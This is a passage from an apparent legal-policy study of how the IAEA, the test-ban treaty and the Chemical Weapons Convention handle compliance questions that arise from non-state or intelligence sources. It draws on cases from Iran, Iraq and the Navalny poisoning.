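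The premise about procedures is right about access but wrong about the agency's purpose. A worrying report does not entitle inspectors to enter an undeclared building, but an analyst in Vienna who reads it is not exercising any right against the state and so needs no procedure in the agreement. Joyner's exception for special inspections also concedes a good deal, because staff can hardly decide whether to seek one without information about undeclared places. In the second round of the debate, which Ford reprinted, Joyner agreed that the agency had properly found Iran non-compliant in 2004, but argued that Iran had since put matters right. Those breaches largely concerned material and work that Iran had failed to declare, and it is difficult to see how the agency could object to them if the completeness of declarations were outside its remit.

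The Board cannot impose its reading on an unwilling state, but the law of treaties treats later practice as evidence of a treaty's meaning if that practice shows that the parties agree. Joyner relies on the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, which gave little weight to resolutions that Japan had not supported. But the court also said that resolutions adopted by consensus may be relevant to interpretation. In 2013 Joyner acknowledged, in Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate*, that the Board had accepted the chairman's 1995 summing-up by consensus, although only as the view of a broad majority. A state that consistently objected would have a better case than one that joined the consensus and only objected 20 years later.

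Even Russia, the most persistent critic of the agency's reforms, does not go as far as Joyner. At an IAEA symposium in October 2014, Berdennikov accepted that the secretariat may use all safeguards-relevant information and may assess signs of undeclared activity in a state without an Additional Protocol (*Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2014). His objections concerned the information's quality, secrecy and fairness, and they apply whether or not Joyner is right.

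### Hostile sources

Some states have worried about the role of intelligence services since the reforms began. In *IAEA Verification Activities*, Maslov and Ustinov (2020), two Russian diplomats in Vienna, recount that Blix told the Board in December 1991 that the agency would be a "paper tiger" if it worked only with what Iraq told it. He proposed that two specialists reporting directly to him should receive outside information and advise him whether to use it. Western governments agreed, but the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, feared that the agency would become another Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services. The Board compromised in February 1992, and its decision left out Blix's appeal to all members to report what they knew about violations elsewhere.

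Some of the information has indeed been false. In 2003 ElBaradei concluded that intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was not genuine (Hibbs 2012, *Intel Inside*). According to Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, Russia gave the agency information in 2002 that cast doubt on the American claims, and in the early 1990s it had disclosed information about South Africa's weapons work. Russia has therefore used the channel it complains about, and its information on Iraq helped to expose errors in the American claims.

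Iran's "nuclear archive" caused a longer dispute. In April 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that Israeli agents had taken half a ton of secret documents from Iran. That September he told the UN General Assembly that the IAEA had not asked Iran any questions about them. Yukiya Amano, the director general, replied that the agency took no information at face value. By early 2020 the agency was asking for access to two undeclared sites, but its reports did not mention the archive. Iran refused, arguing that papers based on fabricated intelligence gave the agency no right to make such requests. In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to grant access. Russia and China voted against, and seven states abstained.

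Iran was right that a tip cannot create a right of access, but the agency keeps any right it already has, even if the tip comes from an unfriendly source. Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol at the time, so the agency had a legal basis for its requests that did not depend on Israel. The authenticity of the archive also mattered less once inspectors had taken their own samples.

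The objection is weaker against a private report that anyone can check. Hibbs notes that agency staff can question the managers of an open-source database directly, whereas a government may degrade its photographs before sharing them, making them harder to authenticate. But publication does not guarantee independence. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph of nuclear yield calculations, which it said had come from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. Readers had no way to trace the graph's origin. The images used by the group that wrote about the fertiliser works are easier to check, but a hostile party could have forged the customs entries behind its shipping records.

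### Evidence that the accused state cannot see

The best-known complaint about secret evidence concerns the "alleged studies", the agency's name for disputed intelligence documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead. Under a work plan agreed in August 2007, the agency was to give Iran access to the documents it held, and Iran was to examine them and report its assessment. But in May 2008 ElBaradei reported that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and could not pass on copies. Iran complained that it had not received the originals. ElBaradei partly sympathised, and in 2009 he urged the governments that had supplied the material to let the agency share more of it.

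The model agreement gives an accused state no express right to see the evidence. The closest provision is paragraph 19, which requires the Board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. Persbo (2012) thought participants in the *Bulletin* debate could usefully have asked whether Iran had such an opportunity in 2006, before the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

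How much a state needs to see probably depends on how the agency uses the document. If inspectors use it only to decide where to take a sample, the state can respond to the laboratory result without knowing who supplied it. If the document is the evidence, for example a memo supposedly written by an Iranian engineer, the state can hardly answer it without seeing it. There is also a case for secrecy, because a copy might expose the person who supplied the document or show a guilty government which building to clean.

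Russia wanted a strict rule on what information the secretariat could use. In 2014 Berdennikov argued that the secretariat should disclose the origin of any information other than its own inspection data, and defend the information's credibility in open discussion at the Board. He thought third-party information should count only if the provider had submitted it officially and openly, and complained that third parties now included "even private individuals". By 2020 Maslov and Ustinov described a milder test, under which the secretariat could rely on such information if it was ready to defend it openly before member states. Western governments regarded even this milder test as micromanagement.

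The group's report on the fertiliser works is open but not official, so the 2014 rule might exclude it unless a government forwarded it. It would probably pass the milder test, because nothing in it is secret.

The objection regains some force if a group relies on an unnamed insider or on data it may not share. Publication also has the drawback of alerting the state, which may then have months to alter the site before any inspector arrives.

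### Selective tips and Russia's challenge

The older safeguards system was rigid but even-handed. The number and type of inspections depended on a state's facilities and the amount of material in them, so similar plants received similar treatment in friendly and unfriendly countries. Under the state-level concept, the secretariat uses everything it knows about a country to decide how to apply safeguards there. A government with good satellites can therefore influence where the agency looks by sharing information about its rivals and withholding it about its friends.

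Russia began to challenge the concept at a Board meeting in June 2012, to the surprise of other delegations. Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, reconstructed the objections from interviews. Russia disliked the use of intelligence and wanted a list of the factors the agency would apply to each state. It also asked that the Board, not the secretariat, approve the approach. Russia also complained of double standards, because the Board had found Iran non-compliant but not South Korea, which had failed to report enriching uranium with a laser. Some Western experts agreed in principle, although many thought South Korea's lapses minor beside Iran's long record of deception. Most of the people Hibbs spoke to believed that Russia's real quarrel was with the United States.

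The secretariat responded in the 2014 document by promising to apply uniform procedures to all states with the same type of agreement and to keep nuclear accounting at the centre of its work. It also said it would not use the concept to obtain the protocol's extra access from a state that had not accepted the protocol. The General Conference added that only objective factors should determine how the agency applies safeguards. Berdennikov welcomed these promises but wanted an exhaustive list of factors. He also proposed that, for states without a protocol, the secretariat should first seek clarification of any suspicious signs and take the matter to the Board if the answer did not satisfy it.

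These assurances cover how the agency treats the information it receives, so they cannot correct an imbalance in what it receives. If one country has enemies with satellites and another does not, analysts who treat every tip alike will still have more questions for the first. Maslov and Ustinov go further, but they exaggerate when they claim that third-party information was the basis of almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance. Romania's government reported itself, and the agency detected North Korea's non-compliance through its own samples.

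In 2018 Ford, by then a US assistant secretary of state, accused Russia in *The Challenge and the Potential of U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* (New Paradigms Forum) of trying to undermine support for the concept. In 2025 Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations was still expressing "serious concerns" about the reform and asking for a comprehensive report.

Selectivity is probably at least as serious a problem with private reports as with secret intelligence. Research groups study countries that interest their readers and funders and whose languages they can read, and no rule requires them to be impartial. But private reports can also correct some of the bias in secret intelligence, since commercial satellites photograph allies and enemies alike and a private analyst may publish what a friendly government would rather ignore. The agency can reduce the problem by searching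 open sources for every state itself instead of waiting for reports.

### Iran's objections in 2025 and 2026

Iran raised several of these arguments again when the director general reported on its past nuclear work on 31 May 2025. The government's statements appear in full in Soldier of the Pen's *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report*, a blog post by a former IAEA staff member. Iran made four main legal points:

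| Iran's objection | The agency's position | Does it matter if the source is private? |
|---|---|---|
| The report relies on forged documents from Israel, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Staff test outside information, and inspectors found uranium particles at the sites | Yes, because others can check published images |
| A 2015 Board resolution closed the file on past activities | The open questions concern material that Iran had to declare under its safeguards agreement | No |
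| The early-design rule is voluntary, and Iran has suspended it | Iran cannot suspend the rule on its own | No |
| No rule limits the level of enrichment, so the director general has no right to express concern about it | Enrichment under safeguards is not forbidden, but uranium enriched to 60% is a serious concern | No |

Iran's case on the early-design rule is weak, because its agreement allows such arrangements to change only if both sides consent. Its case on enrichment levels is stronger, and the former staff member, who rejects most of Iran's complaints, thinks it may have a point there. But an expression of concern is not a finding of breach, and Iran's enrichment level did not by itself violate the safeguards agreement.

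After the attacks of June 2025, the dispute shifted from evidence to access. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and its officials argued that the safeguards agreement has no procedure for inspecting bombed facilities. The agency answers that the agreement remains in force, and it told Iran in January 2026 that it still needs declarations and access.

Iran's argument has some merit if inspectors want to survey the damage. According to Soldier of the Pen's *NPT Safeguards Fundamentals* (2025), inspectors do not visit sites to assess damage or count centrifuges. But they must account for the uranium, and Iran must report any that it moved. Commercial satellite images showed lorries outside the underground enrichment plant at Fordow shortly before the United States bombed it. The images could not show what the lorries were carrying, but they gave the agency a reason to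 ask Iran whether it had moved uranium.

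## Questions and access under the Additional Protocol

An Additional Protocol lets the IAEA follow up an outside finding without a special inspection. If the agency receives information that contradicts the state's wider declaration or suggests an omission, staff ask the state to explain. If the explanation does not settle the matter, inspectors may visit the location. The protocol calls this visit "complementary access" rather than "inspection", the term used in the safeguards agreement.

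### What the state declares

Article 2 of the model protocol, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lists what the state must declare. The main declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and the state must update it by 15 May each year. It covers government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if no nuclear material is involved, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. It also covers uranium mines, larger stocks of raw uranium, factories that make certain equipment such as centrifuge parts, and general plans for the next ten years. For private research on enrichment and a few other sensitive processes, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report.

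The Additional Protocol requires a state to declare more than its safeguards agreement does, so outsiders can contradict more of what it reports. A photograph of a workshop that makes centrifuge parts would not conflict with the state's accounts under its safeguards agreement, because the workshop may hold no nuclear material. The protocol requires the state to declare the workshop, so the photograph can show that a declaration that omits it is incomplete.

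### From a question to a visit

The IAEA may not check a state's declaration "mechanistically or systematically". It can generally visit a place where the state has declared no nuclear material only to resolve a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it. The protocol does not define "question" or "inconsistency".

A committee of member states negotiated the text between July 1996 and April 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the debates from the summary records. Brazil proposed that only a "significant" inconsistency should justify a visit. The committee declined, because a state could then have resisted a visit by arguing that the inconsistency was minor. Other states tried and failed to remove the word "completeness", which lets the secretariat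 ask about things the state has left out. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the secretariat decides whether a question exists, although it should consult the state where practical. A fairly modest outside finding can therefore be enough for the secretariat to raise a question. If the secretariat abuses this discretion, the Board can restrain it through the budget or orders to the director general.

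Under Article 4.d, the agency must give the state an opportunity to clarify the matter, normally before asking for access. It may ask for access first if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for instance because someone is clearing the building. Even then, it may not draw any conclusion until the state has had a chance to reply. An IAEA official who endorsed a newspaper's accusation on the day it appeared would probably breach this rule.

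The article obliges the agency to offer the opportunity but does not expressly oblige the state to take it. The state's duty to clarify, in Article 2.c, covers only information in its declaration. The agency can respond to an unanswered letter by asking for access, so a government would gain little by arguing that it need not answer questions about a building it never mentioned.

The agency must give written notice of a visit at least 24 hours ahead, stating its reasons and what inspectors will do. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for other work, they can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may accompany the inspectors but not delay them.

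### The places open to access

Article 5 divides the country into groups of places, with weaker rights for the IAEA the further it moves from declared nuclear material:

| Place | When the IAEA may go | If the state cannot give access | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site, and other places with declared nuclear material, ore or certain wastes (5.a) | Selectively, to check that nothing undeclared is there; no question needed | No exception | Observe, take environmental samples, measure radiation and make other listed checks |
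| Decommissioned facilities (5.a) | To confirm that they remain out of use | No exception | Much the same |
| Other declared places, such as research centres and equipment factories (5.b) | To resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means | Observe, sample, measure radiation, and examine production and shipping records |
| Any other location the IAEA specifies (5.c) | To resolve a question or inconsistency | The same effort, at adjacent locations or by other means | Take environmental samples first, and more only if these leave the question open |

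Article 5.c matters most for non-state information because private groups tend to write about places that a state has not declared. It lets the IAEA choose any location in the country, but at first only for environmental sampling, which means collecting soil, water, plants or swabbed dust to look for traces of nuclear work. Inspectors can hardly avoid seeing some of the location while they take samples, but they may survey it properly, using visual observation and radiation detectors, only if the laboratory results do not resolve the question.

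The exception for a state that is "unable" to provide access came from a dispute about private property. Germany wanted the text to mention constitutional limits on searches. Australia and others replied that a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The compromise requires the state to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency some other way, and the committee's chairman recorded that this was a serious obligation. The exception helps a government that lacks the legal power to open private premises much more than one that is unwilling to open its own buildings.

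A state may also ask for managed access under Article 7, which limits what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that could help others build weapons. The state might, for example, cover a machine or keep inspectors to an agreed route. The arrangements must still let the agency do what it needs to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

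### Whether silence about sources is permission

Articles 4 and 5 do not specify where a question must come from. The rest of the text and the drafting history both favour reading this silence as permission, although silence in a treaty does not always mean that.

One provision of the protocol, Article 2.a.(ix)(b), does specify a source of information. If the IAEA asks, an importing state must confirm what "another State" has told the agency about exports of listed equipment. The drafters therefore knew how to tie a duty to information from governments, but did not do so in the articles on questions and access.

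In 1996, South Korea proposed that the agency should seek samples at undeclared locations only when a question arose from the state's own information and from earlier visits. The secretariat objected that this would exclude open-source information, which it considered important. No other state supported the proposal, and nobody raised it again. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the agency may identify questions from all the information available to it.

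The history is imperfect evidence because the US Department of Energy paid for it, the summary records omit informal talks, and states may have let the Korean proposal drop for reasons they never put on record. Still, the secretariat had told the committee how it understood the text, and the history records no state that disagreed. In Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), Joyner, who rejects the agency's broad view of its powers, treated the history as a credible record of a related debate.

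A private report can prompt the agency to question a state, but the question must still concern the state's declaration, and the agency must still give its reasons and let the state respond.

### Turquzabad and the other Iranian locations

Iran signed its Additional Protocol in 2003 but did not ratify it. From January 2016 it applied the protocol provisionally, as Article 17 permits. A June 2020 statement by the Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna described this application as provisional and voluntary. Iran could end the arrangement, but while it lasted the IAEA treated the protocol's articles as obligations.

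In his UN speech of 27 September 2018, Netanyahu also said that Iran had a "secret atomic warehouse" in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. *Prime Minister Netanyahu's Speech at the United Nations General Assembly (Excerpts)* records him urging Amano to inspect it before Iran finished clearing it out. US intelligence officials told reporters that the claim was misleading, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Officials Dispute Netanyahu's Secret Iranian Nuclear Site Claim*.

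Amano replied on 2 October that the agency made its own assessment of information from third parties and that its inspectors had been to every location in Iran they needed to visit, according to UN News' *Independence of agency 'paramount', stresses UN nuclear chief* (2018). The same day, the Israeli Prime Minister's Office objected in *PMO on the IAEA Statement 2 October 2018* (2018) that Amano had not dealt with Turquzabad, and demanded that inspectors go there at once with Geiger counters. Under the protocol, the agency could have skipped the preliminary letter and visited quickly if delay threatened the evidence, but Amano could not have endorsed the accusation before Iran had a chance to answer.

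Albright, Heinonen and colleagues, a private group, soon compared Israel's claim with commercial satellite images in *Revealed Emptying of the Iranian Atomic Warehouse at Turquz Abad*. They found that Iran had started emptying the site after Israel revealed the nuclear archive, and that the site did not look like the carpet-cleaning works Iran said it was. They recommended that the IAEA visit and take samples. Their work was a useful check on Israel's pictures but not an independent discovery, because Israel had already publicly identified the site. The images could not establish what the containers had held.

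Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019, about five months after the speech. The containers had been removed by then, but the samples contained uranium particles, which the agency reported to the Board that November.

By then the agency was also asking about three other places. It sent Iran a letter about each of them in July and August 2019, citing paragraph 69 of the safeguards agreement and Article 4.d of the protocol. The letters and what followed appear in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), a report of 3 March. A second report, of 5 June, also titled *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), described the suspected activities:

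- At one location, later named as Lavisan-Shian, Iran might have drilled and chemically treated a disc of uranium metal in 2002 or 2003.
- At Varamin, it might have processed and converted uranium ore in 2003.
- At Marivan, it might have stored nuclear material and carried out outdoor explosive tests in 2003. From July 2019 the agency saw signs that someone was cleaning up part of the site.

Iran did not answer the letters or three reminders. On 26 and 27 January 2020 the agency notified Iran that inspectors would visit Varamin and Marivan on 28 and 30 January to take samples under Article 5.c. Iran replied on 27 January that it was "unable" to provide access. In a letter the next day, Iran said instead that it would not recognise allegations about past activities and had no obligation to respond to them. Article 5.c requires a state that is unable to provide access to offer another means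 of resolving the questions, and the agency pointed out on 31 January that Iran had not done so.

The agency did not ask to visit Lavisan-Shian, because the site had been bare since Iran levelled it in 2003 and 2004. Instead, it planned to re-measure uranium metal that Iran had declared in 2003 and kept at a declared facility. An old allegation about an undeclared place can sometimes lead to a check on declared material, which the agency can carry out without the Additional Protocol.

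The IAEA described its sources only in general terms. It said that all the information had gone through "an extensive and rigorous corroboration process", the same one it uses for every state, and that it had given Iran the details behind each request. After talks in Tehran, it sent Iran more material on 21 May 2020, some from open sources and some from what Iran had told the agency in 2003. In its two reports, the agency named neither Israel nor any private analyst. Open sources therefore helped the agency justify its requests, but it did not disclose in the reports whether those sources had prompted the requests.

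Iran set out its legal objections in a note circulated as the IAEA's *Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020). It argued that a treaty cannot give rights to outsiders, so the agency could not base a question on an accusation from a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If correct, this argument would also rule out information from private groups. But whoever supplies a tip exercises no right under the protocol, because the question comes from the agency, which is a party.

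Iran also argued that intelligence material has no legal status because it falls outside the IAEA's definition of open-source information. But that definition covers only one kind of information the agency may use.

Iran's argument about reasons was stronger. Article 4.c requires the agency to state why it wants access, and Iran said it had received only copies of papers that it considered fabricated. But the article does not require the agency to provide proof or name a source. Iran also argued that a visit under Article 5.c should resolve a question about its declaration, not aim directly at ruling out undeclared material. The wording of Article 4 gives this some support, but the protocol's definition of location-specific sampling includes drawing conclusions about undeclared material at the sampled location.

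On 19 June 2020, the IAEA Board called for access in a resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, whose preamble noted the "problems with access to two locations". The Board could act on Iran's refusal without deciding whether the documents behind the requests were genuine.

Iran relented in late August, when Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, visited Tehran. Inspectors took samples at one location within days and at the other in September. Iran and the IAEA called the access voluntary in a joint statement, so Iran did not have to concede that the protocol required it. The uranium particles found in the samples were later part of the background to the Board's 2025 finding of non-compliance.

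In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol. The state news agency, IRNA, attributed the decision to a law passed by parliament (*Iran extends agreement with IAEA for one more month*, 2021).

### The example report, with and without a protocol

Suppose the state with the building beside the fertiliser works has a protocol in force. IAEA staff would compare the research group's report with the state's declaration. If the state has declared no enrichment research, centrifuge factory or plans for an enrichment plant, the report raises a question about whether the declaration is complete.

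The importing state does not have to confirm its imports on the basis of the shipping records alone, because that duty arises only when another state has supplied the information. The agency could ask the exporting country, which may already report its exports of listed equipment every quarter if it has its own protocol. If the exporting country confirms the sale and the pumps are on the list, the importing state has 60 days to respond to the agency's request to confirm the import.

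The agency then writes to the state, which answers that the building is a warehouse. If staff still doubt this, they can give 24 hours' notice and send inspectors to take swabs under Article 5.c. Uranium dust would be strong evidence against the state. Clean swabs would prove less, because the building is new and might not have received any uranium yet. Inspectors could then ask to look around, and rows of centrifuge mountings would be hard to explain in a warehouse. But the state might have removed them while the laboratory was analysing the swabs, so Article 5.c is less effective against a plant that has not started operating.

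If a private company owns the building and the government lacks the power to open it, the state must propose an alternative, such as sampling the drains or the soil outside the fence. If the government owns the building, the state's claim that it cannot provide access is much less convincing. Article 1 applies the relevant parts of the safeguards agreement to the protocol, so the director general can take a refusal to the Board. If the visit goes ahead, the agency must tell the state the results within 30 days of establishing them.

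Without a protocol, the agency could send much the same letter but would have less to compare the report with, because the state would not have to declare centrifuge workshops or research that involves no nuclear material. If the state gave the same answer about a warehouse, inspectors would again need an invitation or a special inspection, even if the group's evidence were just as good. The same applies to a state that has signed a protocol but has neither brought it into force nor agreed to apply it provisionally.

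## Who may ask another state to explain itself, and on what grounds

Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA itself asks a state to explain a suspicious building. Under the test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, it is mainly governments that make such requests, and neither treaty restricts what may prompt one. A government can therefore act on a newspaper article or a private group's report, but the newspaper or group cannot send a request itself.

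### The two procedures

The negotiators of the test-ban treaty regarded the Chemical Weapons Convention as a useful model, according to *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024), a study for Open Nuclear Network, which analyses satellite images of test sites. Under both treaties, states "should, whenever possible" try to settle a suspicion between themselves before requesting an inspection, but a state that needs to act quickly may skip this step. The routes below come from Article IV of the test-ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO, and Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*.

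| Provision | Who may ask | Through whom | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty, paragraph 30 | Any State Party | Directly to the other state | 48 hours |
| Test-ban treaty, paragraph 31 | Any State Party | The director-general, who supplies relevant information the secretariat holds | No deadline |
| Test-ban treaty, paragraph 32 | Any State Party | The Executive Council | 48 hours, plus up to 24 hours to forward the question and 24 to return the answer |
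| Chemical convention, paragraph 2 | Any State Party | Directly to the other state | 10 days |
| Chemical convention, paragraph 3 | Any State Party | The Executive Council, which supplies relevant information it holds | No deadline |
| Chemical convention, paragraph 4 | Any State Party | The Executive Council | 10 days, plus up to 24 hours to forward the question and 24 to return the answer |
| Chemical convention, paragraph 5 | The state under suspicion | The Executive Council, which helps to clarify that state's own situation | No deadline |

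The chemical convention allows more time than the test-ban treaty but requires a fuller answer, including an explanation of how the information supplied resolves the doubt. The test-ban treaty requires only "the clarification", so a government could more easily defend a bare denial. The test-ban treaty's shorter deadline makes sense for a suspected explosion, because some of the traces inspectors would look for soon fade.

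A state dissatisfied with an answer obtained through the Council can ask for further clarification. Under the chemical convention, the Council may then have the director-general set up a group of experts to examine "all available information and data" about the case. If the requesting state is still dissatisfied, it can demand a special session of the Council. It can also ask for a special session of all the parties if the matter is unresolved after 60 days, or sooner if it is urgent. The test-ban treaty has no expert group at this stage, but the requesting state can demand a Council meeting, which may recommend measures against the other state.

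Most questions probably never reach these procedures. In 2003 the United Kingdom told other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention that it had raised gaps in their declarations informally and confidentially. Some states had corrected their declarations or invited British officials to visit. A government can use a non-state report in the same way, and the report's authors may never find out.

### What a question may rest on

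Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must answer a request about any matter that the requesting state "believes" causes doubt or concern. The requesting state need not prove anything first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty omits "believes" and refers to "any matter which may cause concern" about a possible breach, so an accused state could argue that an anonymous blog post should not concern anybody. But the treaty empowers no one to rule on that objection before the answer is due.

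Both treaties regulate the information behind an inspection request but not the grounds for questioning another state, which suggests the drafters left those grounds open on purpose. Chalmers and Wingo likewise found no limits on what information states may exchange during clarification, except those that states impose on themselves.

One provision of the test-ban treaty, however, may limit the grounds for asking. It requires verification activities to be based on "objective information", and the treaty lists clarification as part of its verification system. The requirement might therefore rule out a question based on pure rumour, but it would hardly rule out one based on dated satellite images with coordinates that anyone can check, whoever published them.

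Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require a state to attach evidence to a question, but Russia has argued for a stricter standard. In 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England with Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. The United Kingdom demanded an explanation from Russia through ordinary diplomatic channels. Russia complained that the British should have invoked Article IX formally and supplied "material evidence".

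In a later case, media reports led to a formal question. Russian television reports implied that Russian forces had used riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a weapon in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. Ukraine's representatives repeated the reports at the OPCW. In October 2023 Germany and six other states formally asked Russia whether it had used such agents in combat. Russia answered no and sent Germany questions of its own. It did not avoid its duty to answer by citing the claim's origin in the media. The case is weaker evidence about the standing of private researchers' information, because the Russian state controls much of the country's television and Ukraine had adopted the claim before Germany asked.

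Because there are no limits, a state can send an opponent more documents than a smaller delegation has time to authenticate, and forgeries may go undetected. The test-ban treaty provides penalties for frivolous inspection requests but not for frivolous questions.

### What a secretariat may do on its own initiative

The OPCW secretariat must tell the Executive Council about doubts over a state's compliance, but only those that arise in its own verification work and that it cannot resolve with the state. A letter from a private group does not trigger this duty, although it might lead staff to recheck a declaration.

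The test-ban secretariat would have less discretion. It must report problems in carrying out its functions but may not state any conclusion about whether a state has complied, according to *Article IV*, a US government analysis of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. When one state requests an inspection in another, the director-general must ask the accused state for an explanation, and that state has 72 hours to reply. The treaty gives the director-general no similar duty when a private group makes the accusation.

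Neither treaty has a specific rule on private letters. The test-ban secretariat's duties include "receiving communications" about the treaty's implementation, with no limit on who may write, so staff could accept a group's letter and acknowledge it. But the secretariat's routine sources of outside data are states and international organisations, so the letter would not count as verification data that staff must share with all parties. Nothing expressly forbids staff to forward it, but a director-general who circulated an accusation unasked would take a political risk, since the accused government is a member of the organisation.

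The letter could reach governments more cautiously through paragraph 31, which lets a state ask the director-general for "appropriate information in the possession of the Technical Secretariat" about a concern. This wording arguably covers a letter in the secretariat's files, although the director-general would decide whether it was appropriate to share.

### The questions about Alexei Navalny

The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk on 20 August 2020. The Cinema for Peace Foundation, a Berlin charity, organised and paid for his flight to a hospital in Berlin, as Lobo and Talmon (2021) recount in *Responsible until proven otherwise*. On 2 September Germany announced that a military laboratory had found a Novichok agent in his samples. The next day the OPCW's director-general said the organisation was monitoring the situation and ready to help any State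 Party that asked. Its experts went to Berlin only after Germany invited them.

A spokesperson said Germany chose this technical assistance over a clarification request because the case was international, not bilateral. Russia was the first to use Article IX. Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days* reports that on 23 September Russia cited paragraph 2 and demanded that Germany hand over test results and biological samples within ten days. Germany replied on 2 October, and Russia called the reply unsatisfactory.

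In December 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and several news organisations used phone and travel records to name officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, who had followed Navalny. In March 2021 the US ambassador to the OPCW told its Executive Council that "several investigative news outlets" had described the assassination attempt in detail (Manso 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Joseph Manso*). At his request, the OPCW published the speech as an official document. This put the journalists' findings on the official record, but Russia had no duty to answer a speech.

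The formal request came on 5 October 2021, when the United Kingdom submitted four questions on behalf of 45 states. Meier and Kelle (2021) summarise them:

- What had Russia done about the incident in light of its obligations under the convention?
- What were the results and conclusions?
- What further steps did it plan?
- How far had its planned cooperation with the OPCW progressed?

The 45 states announced the request in a joint statement, *Addressing the threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2021), which relied on the OPCW's confirmation that Navalny's samples contained a Novichok agent. Neither the statement nor the four questions mention press investigations.

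The omission probably reflects what the states chose to ask. Meier and Kelle point out that the questions concerned Russia's duty to enforce the ban within its own territory and did not directly accuse the state of using a chemical weapon. The states therefore needed to show only that someone had used a nerve agent in Russia, which their laboratory results proved. The journalists' evidence concerned who was responsible, which the questions avoided. A government may lawfully cite press reports, but it will probably gain more support if it can cite laboratory results. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that the OPCW's finding may explain why 45 states joined this request, when only seven joined the 2023 request about riot control agents.

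Russia replied within two days, in the OPCW's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021). The 235-page document included previously confidential letters, news articles and parliamentary questions from a far-right German party. Russia also demanded answers from Germany, France and Sweden by 16 October and asked the secretariat to make sure they complied. Chalmers and Wingo doubt that Russia's questions reflected any real uncertainty about compliance. They also question whether a state can use paragraph 2 to demand answers from the secretariat, which is not a State Party.

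On 18 October Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom replied to Russia. Germany said that Russia already had everything it needed to open an investigation, and France declined a Russian request for legal assistance, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). In November Russia dismissed the replies as "bereft of substance" in a second note, also titled *Request for Circulation of a Document* (OPCW, 2021). It supported its complaint with a BBC Russian Service interview in which Maria Pevchikh, an associate of Navalny, said she had carried a water bottle from his hotel room to Berlin. German military chemists had reported traces of the poison on the bottle. Russia also cited media reports of her visits to Navalny in Germany. Russia, the accused state, thus used journalism more freely in the Article IX exchange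 than the 45 states did in their joint statement and questions.

Later that month, the United Kingdom complained in the OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom* (2021) that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions". The 45 states had received a prompt reply that contained no explanation, and they did not take the questions to the Executive Council.

States did use the Council route after Navalny's death in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, the United Kingdom and four other European countries concluded that someone had poisoned him there with epibatidine, a lethal toxin. In March 2026 the British ambassador, Rampling, called on Russia to answer questions submitted under paragraph 4 (*Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

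### What remains undeveloped in the test-ban procedure

There has been little preparation for using the test-ban procedure. In 2002 a working group of the commission preparing for the treaty's entry into force began to draft guidelines and template letters, but a year later it shelved the work indefinitely.

The treaty encourages states to make "every effort" to clarify a concern before requesting an inspection, but Chalmers and Wingo found no sign that governments agree on what that requires. During the negotiations, Israel, India and Pakistan wanted to make clarification compulsory before the Council considered an inspection. Others feared that this would give a violator time while the evidence faded. Israel, India and Pakistan must still ratify the treaty, so the disagreement could return.

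The treaty does not ban preparations for a test, so it is also unclear whether a state may ask about them. Chalmers and Wingo think governments could reasonably treat signs of an imminent test as a concern, and that commercial satellite images could help them raise and settle such questions. But images of new tunnels are ambiguous, because a state might do similar work to maintain or close an old test site.

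They are wary of strict rules of evidence, which might curb abuse but could also exclude useful new kinds of information. They would prefer governments to discuss their expectations of the procedure beforehand.

### The example report, with and without a government behind it

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any State Party may question the state about the building beside the fertiliser works. The asking government need not endorse the research group's claim about nerve agent or name the group. It could ask what the building is for and why its owner imported corrosion-resistant pumps. Answering only "warehouse" would probably not satisfy the convention, because that does not explain the pumps or the ventilation.

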